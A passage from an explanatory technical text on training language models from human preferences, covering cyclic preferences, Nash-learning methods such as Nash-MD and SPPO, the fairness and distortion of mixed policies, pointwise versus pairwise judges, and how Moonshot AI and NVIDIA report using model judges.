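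They also argue that a scalar reward depends more than a joint model does on which responses appear in its training data. In the earlier example, the fitted scores put E above D only because E does so well against F, so removing F from the data would put D above E. A joint model could predict that 60% of people prefer D to E with or without F in the data.

A natural way to look for the balance is to raise each response's probability according to its win rate against the current policy:

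$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,\Pr(y\succ\pi_t)\big)$$

where η is the step size. With η = 1, the shares of 60%, 20% and 20% become 59.9%, 18.7% and 21.4%. SPPO, the self-play method used in the experiments with vector models, approximates this update. It trains the new policy so that, for each sampled response,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\approx\eta\left(\Pr(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\right)$$

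A response that wins more than half the time becomes more probable, and one that wins less than half becomes less probable.

SPO, from *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), also rewards each sample by its win rate against others from the same policy. SPO's target is called a minimax winner. The paper tests the method on simulated control tasks, not on language models.

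The update may not converge when preferences form a cycle. In the health example, the policy moves from A towards C, then B, then A again, and no step brings it closer to the equal mix, as measured by KL divergence. With small steps, the average of all the policies during training approaches the equal mix, but the final policy may strongly favour whichever answer was doing well when training stopped. Storing every past policy to compute this average would be impractical for a large language model.

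Munos and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called Nash-MD, which changes the opponent. Instead of playing against its current self, the policy plays against a blend of itself and π_ref, the model before this stage of training:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}$$

The next policy comes from applying the earlier update to this blend. The pull towards π_ref stops the circling, and the successive policies converge to the balance point of a game in which both players are penalised, with weight β, for moving away from π_ref. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every response. For neural networks, the researchers use an approximation.

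They compared the method with ordinary RLHF on text summarisation, using another language model as the judge. Munos, Piot and colleagues (2024) later extended it to multi-turn conversations in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*. In an environment with an explicit reward, the extended method performed as well as training on that reward directly. This suggests that the algorithm works, but it doesn't show a benefit from modelling cyclic preferences, because a single reward can't produce cycles.

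### Whether a mix is fair

A policy that gives A, B and C with equal probability reflects everyone's preferences to some extent. Liu and colleagues see such mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that, when no pair is tied and there is no penalty for leaving π_ref, the Nash policy mixes responses if and only if no response beats every other by a majority. Any mix then contains at least three responses.

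This does not protect a minority in a simple two-way disagreement. If 51% of people want a blunt answer and 49% a gentle one, the Nash policy always gives the blunt one.

Liu and colleagues also prove that as the number of responses grows, it becomes rare for one response to beat all the others. With three annotators who rank responses in the way described earlier, the probability of such a response shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n responses. Like their theorem on cycles, though, this result applies to small panels. In the whole population the annotators come from, the response with the highest worth beats every other, so a Nash policy based on that population would give only that response.

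Even when the policy mixes answers, their shares don't match the group sizes. Suppose 40% of annotators judge the health answers by accuracy, 30% by warmth and 30% by brevity. Then 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. In a three-way cycle, each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the Nash policy gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. The warmth and brevity groups are the same size, but the brevity group's favourite appears twice as often.

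Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy is less sensitive than reward maximisation to small changes in the population. In an example with three nearly equal groups, a slight change makes the reward-maximising policy switch completely from one response to another, while the Nash policy's shares barely change. But the Nash policy can also change sharply if, for example, the accuracy group grows from 49% to 51% and the other two stay equal to each other, which raises A's share from 49% to 100%.

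A mix also doesn't make people better off on average in the health example. Always giving A gives a third of people their first choice, a third their second and a third their last, and so does an equal mix. Mixing only prevents the same group from always getting its last choice. That seems fair when the criteria are matters of taste, but here the chatbot would give C, the least accurate answer, a third of the time. As with the split preferences discussed earlier, it would be better to ask users what they want.

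Another test of fairness is how much average value a method loses. Distortion measures this as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average value to the trained policy's average value. For D, E and F, the fitted scores favour E, which has an average value of 2.8, while the Nash policy would choose D, which has an average of 6. The ratios are about 2.1 for E and 1 for D.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang study this when each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. The more decisively people choose, the less their choices show about how strongly they feel, so every method's distortion grows with a parameter that measures decisiveness. Nash learning's distortion is about half this parameter, the best any method can guarantee. Ordinary RLHF's distortion is at least about twice as large, and with a penalty for leaving π_ref it can grow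 exponentially or without limit, depending on which pairs people compare. This is a stronger argument for Nash learning than the mixing is, although a worst-case guarantee doesn't show how either method performs on typical data.

If a judge reverses every preference with the same probability, below one half, all the margins shrink by the same factor and the Nash policy doesn't change. Errors in estimating individual pairs are a bigger problem. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 52% support, so that the correct policy is an equal mix of the three. If the estimated support for C over A is 49% instead, A appears to beat both of the others and the policy always chooses it. With 1,000 votes on a pair, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so an error of that size isn't unusual.

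### Learning from pairs and scoring singly

Comparing responses during policy training takes a lot of computation, and averaging the comparisons discards much of the information about cycles. Song and colleagues' IRPM, described earlier, avoids these comparisons by training a judge on pairs but having it score each response separately. They point out that random anchors and knockouts also save computation, but that earlier work didn't measure how much these shortcuts reduce performance.

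IRPM trains on about 21,000 human-labelled pairs, after removing those where the preference was slight. The resulting judge beat earlier pointwise judges by an average of 2.8% on three benchmarks and came close to the leading pairwise judges. Song and colleagues also report that it produced better policies than pairwise judges did, with much less computation.

In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to images. Their judge first writes criteria suited to the request and the image, answers yes or no on each, and then gives a single score. They trained it on about 48,000 examples with detailed annotations, and then on about 4,000 pairs.

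At first they rewarded the judge with a formula like Bradley–Terry's, and the scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale, for the same reason that score gaps keep growing in ordinary reward models. Their replacement gives a reward of 1 when a score is on the right side of the other image's average by more than a set margin, and 0 otherwise. With a margin of 1, leads of 2 and 4 points earn the same reward. (One version of IRPM uses the Bradley–Terry formula, and others use a cut-off like this one.)

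Bai and colleagues made their pairs by ranking candidate images according to their rewards. These pairs can't contain cyclic preferences, so fitting a single score to them doesn't lose any.

There is also evidence that comparing responses during training is worth the extra work. *MatrixReward* (2026) builds its reward from judgements on each item of a rubric. The version that compared responses averaged 63.0 on the paper's benchmarks, while a version that built the same kind of reward by scoring each response separately averaged 57.9. The second version still beat the best other pointwise method by 1.8 points, so part of the method's advantage comes from how it combines the judgements.

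### What developers say they use

According to its technical report, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 judges its own responses on tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the answer. It ranks the responses by comparing them in pairs, using general principles, rules against reward hacking and criteria that people wrote for particular kinds of task. During training, the judge also learns from tasks with checkable answers, which is meant to keep its more subjective judgements grounded.

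NVIDIA has changed its method several times. After Nemotron 3 Nano compared responses in a circle, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) went back to comparing all pairs of responses to each prompt, to make the training signal more reliable. In both recipes, the judge writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them, and short responses earn bonuses. Responses in Nemotron 3 Nano had been growing rapidly, mostly because of longer reasoning that the judge never saw. The bonuses cut their length by 30% without reducing accuracy.

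Nemotron 3.5 instead compares each response with a fixed one from another model. This requires fewer comparisons but changes what the policy learns. When responses are compared with one another, as in Nash learning, the policy can shift from a popular answer to one that beats it. Comparison with a fixed response doesn't push the policy away from the answer that beats that response most often, even if people would prefer another answer to it.
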